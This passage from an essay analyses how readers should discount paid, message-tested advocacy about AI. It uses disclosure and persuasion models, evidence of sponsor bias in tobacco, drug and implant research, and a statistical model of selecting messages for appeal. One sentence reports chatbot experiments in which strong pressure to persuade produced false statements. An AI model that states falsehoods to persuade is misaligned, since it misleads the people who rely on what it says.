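The model also allows an outcome in which the buyer ignores the salesman, who knows this and tells her nothing useful. Milgrom set this outcome aside as unreasonable, because a buyer who receives precise, verifiable data would do better to use it. People who dismiss every paid message about AI are behaving like the buyer who ignores the salesman.

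A skeptical reader can infer less about what was left out when space is short. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows her the most favorable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. In the chatbot example, when the advertisement has room for only three studies, the reader can't tell whether those three are the only ones that report harm or all ten do. Unfilled space still counts against the advocate's claim. If the reader knows that there was room for three studies and the advertisement cites only two, belief in harm should fall to 8 percent.

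Milgrom's result depends on the buyer noticing when the salesman leaves something out, and he left open what happens when she doesn't know how much data the salesman has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that full disclosure no longer holds when audiences are unsure what an adviser knows. Without that uncertainty, an audience can get the whole truth from a disloyal adviser as well as from a loyal one, so the adviser's motives don't matter. When the audience is unsure, it is often strictly better off consulting the adviser whose interests are closer to its own.

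The public usually doesn't know how a source selected its evidence. When an AI company publishes three reassuring safety tests, outsiders may not know whether it ran three or thirty. Readers of a safety group's leaflet rarely know how many incidents its staff looked through to find the three they describe. People who don't know this have good reason to care about the source even after confirming every statement.

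### When competition reveals the rest

An advocate's opponents have good reason to publish whatever the advocate omits, but readers can't always rely on this competition to inform them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the conventional wisdom that such competition is enough, using a model where the parties' information is verifiable. They found that an audience that is both skeptical and well informed may not need competition. For an audience that lacks either quality, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for skepticism and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

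The example of the ten studies shows why opposed interests help. Suppose the chatbot's maker also advertises, and both sides can cite as many studies as they like. The advocate cites the three that report harm, the company cites the seven that don't, and a reader can reach 16.5 percent by counting them. The reader doesn't have to suspect anyone or know beforehand that there were ten studies.

Now suppose each side's advertisement has room for only three studies. The reader sees three studies that reported harm and three that did not, and can conclude only that between three and seven of the ten reported harm. That is equally likely whether the chatbot is harmful or harmless, so the reader's belief stays at 50 percent, even though the full set could have justified anything from 16.5 to 83.5 percent.

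Competition also fails if neither side wants people to know something. Suppose an eleventh study found that the chatbot had almost no effect on anyone, good or bad. The group that calls it dangerous and the company that calls it revolutionary would both prefer to leave it out. If AlgorithmWatch's accusation against AI executives is right, the situation there is similar, because companies and safety campaigners would both benefit when AI sounds powerful.

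Courts rely on competition too. Yudkowsky says the theory behind most legal processes is that it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased one. He thinks two clever advocates are almost as good as one curious investigator when a question has only two possible answers, but he notes that real problems often have many sides. An argument about AI that helps neither Leading the Future nor Public First may never get an advertising budget. Unlike a jury, the audience of an AI campaign also rarely hears both sides in full.

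### Persuasion without hiding anything

A persuader can also influence an audience by deciding what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the example of a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of his investigation but may design it however he likes. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation and convict 30 percent if the investigation were perfect.

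If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way and interprets the result correctly.

On average, the prosecutor leaves the judge as suspicious as she was before. She now puts the chance of guilt at 50 percent for 60 defendants and at zero for the other 40, which averages 30 percent. He benefits because she convicts once she reaches 50 percent. Taking her to 90 percent would gain him nothing more, so he gets her to 50 percent for as many defendants as possible.

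A safety group that wanted regulators to block AI systems could likewise commission a test that flags every dangerous system and many safe ones. A company that wanted approval could choose a test that nearly every system passes. Both could publish every result. Even registering a plan in advance, as Social Change Lab did, doesn't stop anyone from choosing a test likely to give a convenient answer.

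If a report states how often a safety test flags safe systems, a regulator can calculate what a flag means without knowing who designed the test. But when an advertisement states only that a system "failed a safety test," the regulator has to guess what the failure means, and the sponsor's identity is a useful clue.

An advocate can also leave the evidence unchanged and supply an interpretation of it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume that an audience already has the data, hears competing stories about what produced it, and finds a story more convincing the better it explains the data.

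Suppose an AI system fails three safety tests and then passes three, and a regulator thinks the system is as likely as not to be safe now. The company says it overhauled the system after the third failure, and that the system would have kept failing if the overhaul hadn't made it safe. A critic says the company switched to tests that any system would pass. Suppose both are wrong, and the tests are so unreliable that any system passes half the time.

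The true explanation gives this sequence of results a probability of 1 in 64. Under the company's story, the three failures were certain and the three passes together had an even chance, so the probability is 1 in 2. A regulator who chose the explanation that better fit the results would believe the company and become sure that the system was safe. As Schwartzstein and Sunderam note, a wrong story is often more persuasive than the right one when the data contain a lot of randomness, because the right one then fits badly.

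The critic's story fits better still, because it makes the results certain whether or not the system is safe. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the regulator stays at 50 percent. To change someone's mind, a story has to imply that the data would have been less likely if the claim were false, and this limits how well it can fit. A story that moves a person from 50 to 90 percent can't give the data an overall probability above about 56 percent. Competing persuaders therefore tend to push one another toward stories that fully explain the data but leave beliefs unchanged. That did no harm here because the tests were worthless, but the same process could lead an audience to disregard good data.

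None of these people hid or misreported a result. To choose between their accounts, the regulator needs information that none of them supplied, such as the test instructions from before and after the third failure.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also found that a persuader with several audiences does better by privately telling each a different story. Public archives of political advertisements make this harder because journalists can compare what a sponsor told different groups.

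### What a choice of words reveals

A listener can also learn from a speaker's choice among true descriptions. Saying that 20 percent of patients die within five years of a treatment is logically equivalent to saying that 80 percent survive, yet people accept the treatment more readily when they hear about survival. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, questioned researchers' usual view that this is irrational. They proposed a stricter standard than logical equivalence, *information equivalence*, which two descriptions meet only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

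Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83 percent of those with the mostly white die said that black had come up three times out of six, compared with 36 percent of those with the mostly black die. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they would have expected.

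A listener who heard only the report could use it to judge which die was more likely. If both dice were equally likely beforehand, a report about black would make it about 70 percent likely that the die was mostly white. An equally true report about white would put that probability at about 21 percent.

Listeners do seem to make such inferences, often without noticing. In another experiment, researchers gave people a full glass of water and an empty one, then asked them to pour water from one to the other and hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup." People handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty one. Similarly, a patient who hears about a mortality rate has some reason to suspect it is higher than usual. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) note evidence that such inferences can account for several well-known framing effects.

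Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe two programs for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. One program would certainly save 200 people, and the other was a gamble. Among those who preferred the certain program, 81 percent described it by the number of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. A committee that heard these descriptions could have guessed the speaker's preference and taken it as advice.

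But wording carries this information only if it depends on what the speaker knows or believes. Suppose a friend who follows AI closely would start with jobs 80 percent of the time if she thought job losses were the main danger, and 30 percent of the time if she didn't. Hearing her start with jobs multiplies the odds that she holds this view by about 2.7. A campaign that starts with jobs because jobs scored best in message tests would do so almost regardless of what it believed, so the multiplier is close to 1.

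*Friend or Foe?* (Leong and McKenzie, 2018) reports a similar loss of information in an experiment with 73 pairs of students. One student in each pair chose how to describe something, and the other guessed the reference point behind the description. In the first 16 rounds, both scored when the guess was right, and the choice of words was informative. In the next 16, the describer scored only when the guess was wrong. The choice of words then stopped depending on the reference point, and the guessers stopped drawing conclusions from it. Every pair played the cooperative rounds first, so fatigue may have contributed.

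Those guessers could see that the rules had changed. People who hear a tested message usually aren't told, and they may infer as much from the campaign's opening topic as from the friend's.

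## What has paid advocacy predicted in disputes that were later settled?

Nobody can yet compare what AI campaigns predict with what happens. But some older disputes about health are now settled, or mostly settled, so we can ask whether people at the time would have done well to distrust anyone with money at stake, or anyone who hired pollsters and publicists.

### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking other people's cigarette smoke to lung cancer. By 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded that passive smoking caused disease. Later research supports that conclusion. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) summarized 16 meta-analyses and found that passive smoking significantly raised the risk of eleven health problems, though apparently not of eight others.

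For years, however, some review articles concluded that passive smoking was harmless. In 1998 Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews to find out why they disagreed. They recorded each article's methodological quality, peer-review status, health outcomes, year of publication and any author ties to the tobacco industry. Only the industry ties were associated with the conclusion, as Bero later wrote in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. Reviews that found passive smoking harmless were about 90 times more likely to have tobacco funding than reviews that found it harmful.

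A figure that large is probably a ratio of odds, which such studies usually report. Suppose 10 percent of independent reviewers had found passive smoking harmless, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of 10 to 1, so about 91 percent of reviewers with industry ties would have found it harmless. Someone who knew only who had paid for a review could usually have guessed its conclusion.

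A verdict of "harmless" from such a reviewer was therefore nearly worthless as evidence. Judging the reviews by their methods would not have helped much, because a review's quality did not predict its conclusion.

Barnes and Bero's comparison can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, readers would have seen too many reassuring reviews.

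Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, which show some of what readers of those reviews were missing. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany. The laboratory's coordinator sent its findings to executives in the United States, who decided what to publish. They withheld evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The published work included a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea.

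The industry also set out to undermine Hirayama's study. Its representatives argued that he had misclassified some of his subjects, for instance by counting smokers as non-smokers. To support this argument, tobacco companies paid for a Japanese study, which a law firm that represented them managed. The published article acknowledged tobacco funding but did not mention the law firm, and its only named author was an industry consultant. E. Yano, one of the study's original Japanese investigators, had kept the data. He found that the article left out results that did not support the argument, and that including them changed the article's conclusion.

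But some of the tobacco industry's criticisms of the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of passive smoking were valid. Bero, a critic of the industry, writes that the agency revised its report in response and that the changes improved it. If officials had ignored the comments because they came from the industry, they would have published a worse assessment, though probably sooner, since they would have had far fewer comments to consider.

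### Company-funded drug trials

Tobacco companies were defending a product that kills people, so a financial stake may have had a larger effect on them than it usually does. Drug companies are a more ordinary example, and researchers have compared thousands of their trials with trials run by others.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Only four papers had examined whether sponsors also underreported harms, too few to settle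 the question.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so a doctor who read only the conclusions would have been misled more than one who read the results.

These ratios don't isolate the effect of money, because a company may pay for trials only of drugs that already look promising, or test its drug against a weak competitor. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies do both, and avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three trials of the same two drugs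 with other funding, Effexor did better in only one.

Oostrom repeated this comparison across double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The table shows how the same drug performed against the same competitors with and without its maker's involvement in the trial.

| Measure | Maker not involved | Maker involved |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported efficacy, in standard deviations | 0.35 | 0.52 |
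| Trials reporting a statistically significant improvement | 24% | 34% |
| Trials in which the drug came out best | 39% | 67% |

A drug doesn't become 49 percent more effective because its maker pays for the trial, so some of these reports must have been misleading. Most of the difference came from which trials companies published. Trials had similar patients, doses and lengths whoever paid for them, but they were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the gap shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and habits were changing at the same time.

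So the sponsors biased the evidence mostly by choosing which trials to publish. Readers can't detect this by examining the published trials, but they can correct for it if they find out which trials a company ran.

Sponsorship made an even bigger difference when Oostrom compared only company-funded trials, as one would expect if each company's trials favored its own drug. Someone who reads both companies' trials at least learns that they disagree.

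A favorable result is especially uninformative when nearly every trial has one. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80 percent of trials that combined industry money with other sources. These rates are surely high in part because the sample contains only the most cited trials, and doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works.

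### Silicone breast implants

In the dispute over silicone breast implants, both sides had a stake, and the evidence mostly supported the manufacturers on the most alarming question, whether silicone caused serious illnesses that affected the whole body. Many women with implants had developed such illnesses and blamed the silicone. Hundreds of thousands of patients were in a legal fight with major companies over billions of dollars. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted the use of silicone gel implants.

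Congress asked for an independent review, and the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, appointed a committee of 13. The government paid for all of its work. *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (Bondurant, Ernster and Herdman, 1999) reported that these illnesses appeared to be about as common among women without implants as among women with them, so the committee was convinced that the implants were not the cause in most cases. Its chair said it had found no definite evidence linking implants to cancer, immune diseases or neurological problems (CancerNetwork, *IOM finds no link between silicone implants and cancer*).

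The women's accounts could all have been accurate. Bondurant and colleagues estimated that 1.5 to 2 million American women had received implants. If 1 percent of women develop an illness regardless of implants, 15,000 to 20,000 of them would have it. An advocate could therefore present thousands of moving, truthful cases without showing that implants were to blame. This is why the committee gave far more weight to studies that compared women with and without implants than to reports of individual patients.

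The committee still found that ruptures, painful hardening and other local complications were quite common with the manufacturers' implants. Some women said they had heard that their implants "would last a lifetime" and then needed repeated surgery.

California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS* quoted Sybil Goldreich, who ran an information service for women with silicone problems and found the report's conclusions hard to accept because "those studies are paid for by the manufacturers." Tommy Jacks, a lawyer for women suing the manufacturers, doubted that the report would be the last word. Goldreich's suspicion was reasonable, given how tobacco companies had behaved, but the funding alone didn't make the studies wrong. Anyone who discounted claims because of financial interest would also have had to discount Jacks's, since his clients stood to gain from the opposite answer.

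The dispute has not completely ended. Some patients and doctors now speak of "breast implant illness", a varied set of symptoms that includes fatigue, joint pain and poor concentration. *Breast Implant Illness and Autoimmune/Inflammatory Syndrome Induced by Adjuvants* notes that the FDA has acknowledged reports of such symptoms with every type of implant. *Breast implant iatrogenics*, by doctors who have treated many of these patients, argues that implants cause the symptoms and that many physicians wrongly deny it. But *Biofilm-derived oxylipin 10-HOME–mediated immune response in women with breast implants*, a laboratory study that takes the symptoms seriously, says existing research shows no definite link between implants and autoimmune or connective tissue disease. The 1999 committee had already explained that claims about a less clearly defined illness are hard to settle, because the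 proposed symptoms are common in the general population and, without some distinctive sign, nobody can tell which cases, if any, come from the implant.

So the evidence did not bear out the original alarm about well-defined diseases, while the newer claim remains open.

### Professional persuasion

Tobacco companies used public opinion research as well as friendly scientists. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the industry's trade association that the best long-term answer to worries about passive smoking was to develop and publicize medical evidence that it was harmless.

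Anti-smoking campaigners hired professionals too. From 2000, the national "truth" campaign used polished television advertising to turn American teenagers against smoking. Someone who distrusted any message from an advertising agency would have rightly doubted the tobacco industry's claims about passive smoking, but would also have doubted the campaign's correct message that smoking is deadly.

Two campaigns can't establish a pattern, but Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied a larger group. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*, he used later evidence to judge 31 public warnings about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971. Eighteen of the 31 turned out to be valid. Warnings that sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to publicize were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest.

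The origin of a warning was a better guide. Warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were more often true than those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more often true when the news was not already full of other health scares. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* was one exception, since she was not working as a scientist at an institution and her readers had just lived through other scares.

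Mazur covered only 31 cases and could have missed a modest difference between publicized warnings and others. Extra publicity is also different from choosing among twenty tested messages. The chatbot experiments showed that strong pressure to persuade can produce false statements, so professional technique may still be evidence about how accurate the details are. But it seems to be a poor guide to whether the main claim is true, because people with true claims want to persuade the public as much as people with false ones.

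A financial stake has more predictive value than message testing. Drug trials let us compare people with and without a stake on the same question, and those with a stake report results more favorable to their financial interests. The two are easy to confuse because a group that can afford a lot of message testing usually has rich backers with a stake. Someone who learns that a campaign hired a polling firm should mainly ask who paid the firm and what they stood to gain.

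### The disputes people remember

Tobacco, the usual example in discussions of paid advocacy, is not a typical case. Bero points out that we know about the tobacco industry's tactics largely because of lawsuits, and that the public rarely gets such a view inside an industry. Her account appears in a European Environment Agency series made up mostly of cases in which people ignored early warnings.

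A collection like that can make companies seem wrong far more often than they are. Suppose companies defend their products in 100 disputes and are right in 70. Historians write about 20 of the 30 disputes in which a company was wrong, but only 5 of the 70 in which it was right. Someone who read all 25 histories would think companies were wrong 80 percent of the time, when the true figure was 30 percent.

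Critics of regulation have also collected cases that support their view. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases, mostly from a handful of books and websites, in which somebody had claimed that governments regulated a danger that was not real. About a third of the dangers were real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Only four cases were regulatory false alarms: the 1976 US swine flu vaccination program, the warning labels on saccharin, the restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

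That count includes only cases in which a government acted and later evidence strongly indicated that there was no danger. Hansen and Tickner did not count the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government stopped the vaccinations. For judging advocates, though, the claim is one of the clearest false alarms on the list, because large studies found no such link and the scare led some British parents not to vaccinate their children.

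Experts also disagree about which disputes are over. Hansen and Tickner put breast implants among the unsettled cases, despite the Institute of Medicine's report. They also consider a 1959 scare about weedkiller on cranberries unsettled, though the review of Mazur's book calls it false. Hansen and Tickner favor precaution, and other researchers might have sorted the 88 cases differently.

The drug comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem. Oostrom began with nearly every available trial of certain drugs, including little-known ones, so her results don't depend on which scandals became famous. Her finding and Cochrane's are therefore a better guide to the usual effect of a financial stake than the factor of 90 from the tobacco reviews.

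### How far the comparison extends to AI

Some claims about AI closely resemble these medical claims. For example, researchers can test whether a chatbot harms teenagers by comparing those who use it with those who don't. If the chatbot's maker pays for the study, readers can reasonably expect the same problems as in the drug trials, including the possibility that other studies went unpublished.

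The Institute of Medicine could compare illness in women with and without implants, but nobody can test a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by comparing worlds that built very powerful AI with worlds that did not. People have to rely on partial evidence, such as how current systems behave, and on arguments about what that evidence implies for later systems. A forecaster therefore has more room for judgment than someone reporting a drug trial with a standard outcome.

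A stake may have more influence when researchers have more room for judgment. The gap was modest in drug trials, where researchers had to report measurements, and very large in the passive smoking reviews, where reviewers decided what a body of research meant. Even in the drug trials, sponsors' conclusions were more favorable than their results justified. But the tobacco industry's unusual determination could account for much of the difference, so we can't estimate from these cases how strongly a stake affects an AI forecast.

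Medicine also has many studies by people who don't profit from the answer, and sponsors' bias was measured by comparing their studies with these. A similar baseline is harder to find for AI, because many of the people who know most about the technology work for companies that sell it or groups that want to restrict it.

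## How large should the discount for a tested message be?

Past disputes show how much a financial stake can bias what people report, but they provide no similar estimate for message testing. A simple illustrative model can show what the discount depends on, but its numbers don't describe any real campaign.

### Merit and appeal

Suppose a message's strength, as a reader feels it, is s = m + a. *Merit*, m, is how good a reason the message gives for its conclusion. *Appeal*, a, is everything else that makes it convincing, such as a catchy phrase or a frightening picture. The reader feels only the total, s.

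Merit and appeal each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neither predicts the other. A message with a merit of 1 therefore gives a better reason than about 84 percent of messages do.

A reader sees an untested message that feels very strong, with s = 2. Merit and appeal vary equally, so on average each contributes half of s, and the expected merit is 1.0. In general, expected merit is s times merit's share of the total variance, which here is 1 ÷ (1 + 1). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the same formula for AI systems trained to earn high scores from an imperfect judge.

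So even an untested message deserves only half the credit it seems to, though nobody has done anything wrong. Felt strength equals merit on average across all messages, but it is a mistake to infer that the two are equal among the messages that feel strongest. The statistician Stephen Senn (2008) compares this mistake to concluding that Europeans are Greek because Greeks are European. Below, "discount" means only the further reduction for testing, after this first adjustment.

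### Choosing among different arguments

Suppose a campaign has 18 arguments for an AI law, each with its own merit and appeal. It picks the one that feels strongest, and the reader finds that this argument has s = 2. The argument's expected merit is still 1.0, the same as if the campaign had picked it at random.

The campaign chose by felt strength, s, alone, and the reader already knows s, so s screens off the selection. Learning that 17 other arguments felt weaker gives her no information about how much of this argument's 2 is merit.

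Philip Dawid pointed out this feature of Bayesian reasoning in 1994, and many statisticians find it hard to accept. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains it with an experiment on ten drugs. A researcher who knows how much drugs of this kind usually vary has, in effect, already seen thousands of them, so the nine that did worse in the experiment add almost nothing to that knowledge.

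Senn (2008) also checked the result by simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*. He generated a thousand groups of ten drugs and made the measurement error so large that a researcher should believe only a fifth of any measured effect. In half the groups he picked a drug at random, and in the other half the one with the best measurement. The true effect rose by 0.19 for each point of measured effect among the drugs picked at random and by 0.20 among those with the best measurement, a difference due to chance.

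This seems to conflict with a well-known result that Smith and Winkler named in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54.

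The two results are consistent. On average, the strongest-feeling of 18 arguments has a felt strength of 2.57, of which 1.29 is merit and about the same amount is appeal. A reader who takes the felt strength at face value will overestimate the argument's merit by about 1.29, while a reader who halves it will be right on average. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment and call it "disciplined skepticism". Selection doesn't change the correct adjustment, but forgetting it does more harm under selection because the reader sees more messages that feel strong.

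The reader must therefore know roughly how much arguments vary in merit. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where anyone could get such probabilities. A wrong guess does more harm after selection than before it. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 genetic effects and picked out the 932 that looked most interesting. An analyst who knew how the effects were distributed could state ranges that contained the truth 95 percent of the time, even for those 932. When an analyst assumed nothing about the distribution, ranges meant to be equally reliable contained the truth for 95 percent of all the effects but only 65 percent of the selected ones.

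### Choosing among wordings of one argument

Now suppose the campaign has one argument and writes 18 versions of it. Every version has the same merit, so the campaign can only be selecting for appeal. In this case the reader does need to apply an extra discount.

Senn's drug example has a corresponding version in which the researcher takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them at random into ten sets of 20, and reports the average of the best set. The drug is the same in every set, so the best set came out ahead by luck, and readers have to allow for that.

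The same is true of exams. Suppose, to restate an example from Yekutieli in terms of resits, that ability and luck on the day each have a standard deviation of 1, and a university admits anyone who scores above 0. A student who took the exam once and scored 1 has an expected ability of 0.5. If every student may resit until they pass, a passing score of 1 implies an expected ability of only about 0.1. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, gives the general rule that a correction is necessary if the quantity of interest stays fixed while someone redraws the data, and unnecessary if each try draws both a new quantity and new data.

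To work out the discount, we need to know how much appeal the winning version is likely to have. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the average of the highest of several draws from a bell curve, which is 0.85 for three draws and 1.82 for 18. The variance of that highest value is about 0.56 for three draws and 0.28 for 18. The reader subtracts the average highest appeal from the felt strength, then multiplies the remainder by merit's share of the variance:

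- Best of 3 wordings: (2 − 0.85) ÷ (1 + 0.56) = 0.74
- Best of 18 wordings: (2 − 1.82) ÷ (1 + 0.28) = 0.14

These are slight underestimates, because the highest of several draws doesn't exactly follow a bell curve. The exact values are 0.75 and 0.16, so the discounts are 25 and 84 percent of the credit an untested message would get.

The table gives exact figures for a message with s = 2. The last column shows the discount if appeal, with a standard deviation of 0.3, varies much less than merit.

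| Wordings tried | Average highest appeal | Expected merit | Discount | Discount if appeal varies little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.36 | 64% | 19% |
| 18 | 1.82 | 0.16 | 84% | 23% |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.42 | over 100% | 33% |

For the last column, an untested message gets 2 ÷ (1 + 0.09) = 1.835, because nearly all of its felt strength must be merit. The best of 18 tested messages gets (2 − 0.3 × 1.82) ÷ (1 + 0.09 × 0.28) = 1.418, which is 23 percent less.

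If we assume that each point of merit doubles the odds of the conclusion, a reader who starts out 50 percent confident in it should end at about 67 percent after the untested message, 63 percent after the best of three wordings and 53 percent after the best of 18.

Nobody has measured how much AI messages differ in appeal compared with merit, so the gap between 84 and 23 percent matters more than either figure. The persuasion research described earlier suggests that style makes little difference, which would favor the last column. But the first columns could be more accurate for a headline, where readers see little besides the wording.

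The discount also shrinks as the message gets stronger. If the best of 18 wordings feels like a 3, its expected merit is 0.92 instead of 1.5, a discount of 39 percent. Good wording alone seldom produces a 3, so the argument probably has some merit. If a campaign tried a hundred wordings and its best feels like only a 2, the argument is probably worse than average.

### Which case is a real campaign?

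Most campaigns do some of both. The 18 messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, for example, were three on each of six themes. If we treat each theme as a separate argument and its three messages as wordings, the overall winner calls for the best-of-3 discount of 25 percent. Choosing among the six themes adds nothing to it. Someone who knew only that the campaign had tested 18 messages might have taken off 84 percent. (The three messages on a theme also differed in content, so even 25 percent may be too much.)

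Andrew Ng's complaint that campaigners switched from extinction to jobs looks weaker under the model, because an argument about jobs is no worse for having tested better than one about extinction.

This doesn't excuse the advertisement that cited three alarming studies out of ten, because those studies all measured whether one chatbot harms teenagers, like ten sets of measurements of one drug. A reader can ignore the arguments that the one about jobs beat when judging whether it is a good argument, but not when judging whether AI is dangerous overall, because the other 17 also bear on that question.

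An in-between case is a campaign whose arguments all rest on the same few reports, so that if one is weak, the others probably are too. Senn's 2008 note covers this case using drugs from one chemical family, which share a family average. Suppose half of the variation in merit is common to all of a campaign's arguments. If the strongest of 18 feels like a 2, its expected merit is then about 0.61, a discount of 39 percent.

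Senn found that once a researcher has the results for the whole family, the family's average affects what to believe about the winner, but the fact that it won does not. So a campaign that publishes every version of a message it tried lets readers correct for the selection. If the 18 wordings of one argument felt like a 0.2 on average, someone who read them all could put the argument's merit at about 0.19, and the best wording, which felt like a 2, would no longer mislead them.

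### Noisy tests and unusual readers

Real tests have errors, so a campaign can miss the most appealing wording. The model has not included this so far. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the variation in scores, the winner of 18 wordings has an average appeal of 1.29 instead of 1.82. The expected merit of a message that feels like a 2 then rises from 0.16 to 0.44, and the discount falls from 84 to 56 percent.

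Many AI messages have been through much less accurate tests than that. In the model, O'Keefe's 58 percent success rate for persuasiveness ratings corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between score and appeal. Choosing the highest-scoring of 18 wordings with such a test justifies a discount of only about 21 percent, even if the wordings differ greatly in appeal.

A reader who differs from the test audience also needs a smaller discount. If a wording's appeal to the audience correlates at 0.5 with its appeal to the reader, the best-of-18 discount is about 40 percent. With no correlation there is no discount, because the campaign has in effect picked a wording at random for this reader.

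The correction can also raise the estimate of a message's merit. A phrase that a campaign chose to please conservatives may irritate liberals. If the correlation is −0.5 and the message still feels like a 2 to a liberal, its expected merit is about 1.6, higher than if nobody had tested it. People who are persuaded by an advertisement aimed at their political opponents have some reason to take it more seriously than usual.

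### When the test rewards evidence

Audiences sometimes prefer a message because it contains better evidence, as the conservatives in Engagious's groups did when they heard about the Hugging Face break-in. In the extreme case, suppose a panel of experts checks 18 arguments and chooses purely on merit. If the winner feels like a 2 to an ordinary reader, its expected merit is 1.84, compared with 1.0 for an untested argument. The calculation is the same as for the best of 18 wordings, with merit and appeal swapped, so testing now raises the argument's expected merit by as much as the earlier discount lowered it.

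Large real differences between the options help too. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart. The option with the highest estimate is then the best one 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.85 for equal options. With gaps three times as wide, it falls to 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. So if a campaign tests one strong piece of evidence against two weak ones, the test will usually find the strong one, and the reader loses little by trusting the result.

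Campaigns that select too strongly for appeal can also end up with worse arguments. The bell curve assumes that extreme appeal is about as rare as extreme merit. Suppose instead that one argument in a hundred contains an unnoticed falsehood that adds 5 points to its appeal. An argument that feels like a 3 is probably an ordinary good one, with an expected merit of about 1.4. An argument that feels like a 5 is more likely to contain the falsehood, and its expected merit is only 0.4.

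*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on how to reason about AI systems, draws the same distinction. Simple noise is easy to handle, because Bayesian adjustment removes its effect on average. The harder problem is that strong optimization can reach a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal, and weaker optimization may give no warning of this. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the quality of the AI system's work stopped rising with its measured score, though it should have kept rising if simple noise were the only problem. A campaign that picks from 18 messages will rarely reach that range, but one that uses software to generate and test thousands of drafts might, so a reader has reason to be suspicious of a message that seems impossibly good.

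### When rivals test as well

If two opposing campaigns each pick the best of 18 wordings, both messages gain about the same amount of appeal. Two messages that seem equally convincing then have equal expected merit, just as they would if neither had been tested. A reader who knew about only one side's testing, and discounted only that side's message, would wrongly favor the other.

When both sides have tested their messages equally, a difference in appeal is better evidence of a difference in merit than it would be without testing. If one message feels like a 3 and the other like a 2, their expected merits are 0.92 and 0.16, a gap of 0.76, compared with 0.5 without testing. The gap is larger because the most appealing of 18 wordings varies less than a single wording does, so more of the difference between the messages comes from merit.

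This works only if the reader hears both sides and both tested about the same number of wordings. Suppose one campaign could afford to try only three wordings while its rival tried 18, and both messages feel like a 2. The expected merit is 0.75 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so the reader should favor the side that tested less, even though the two messages feel equally strong.

### A procedure for readers

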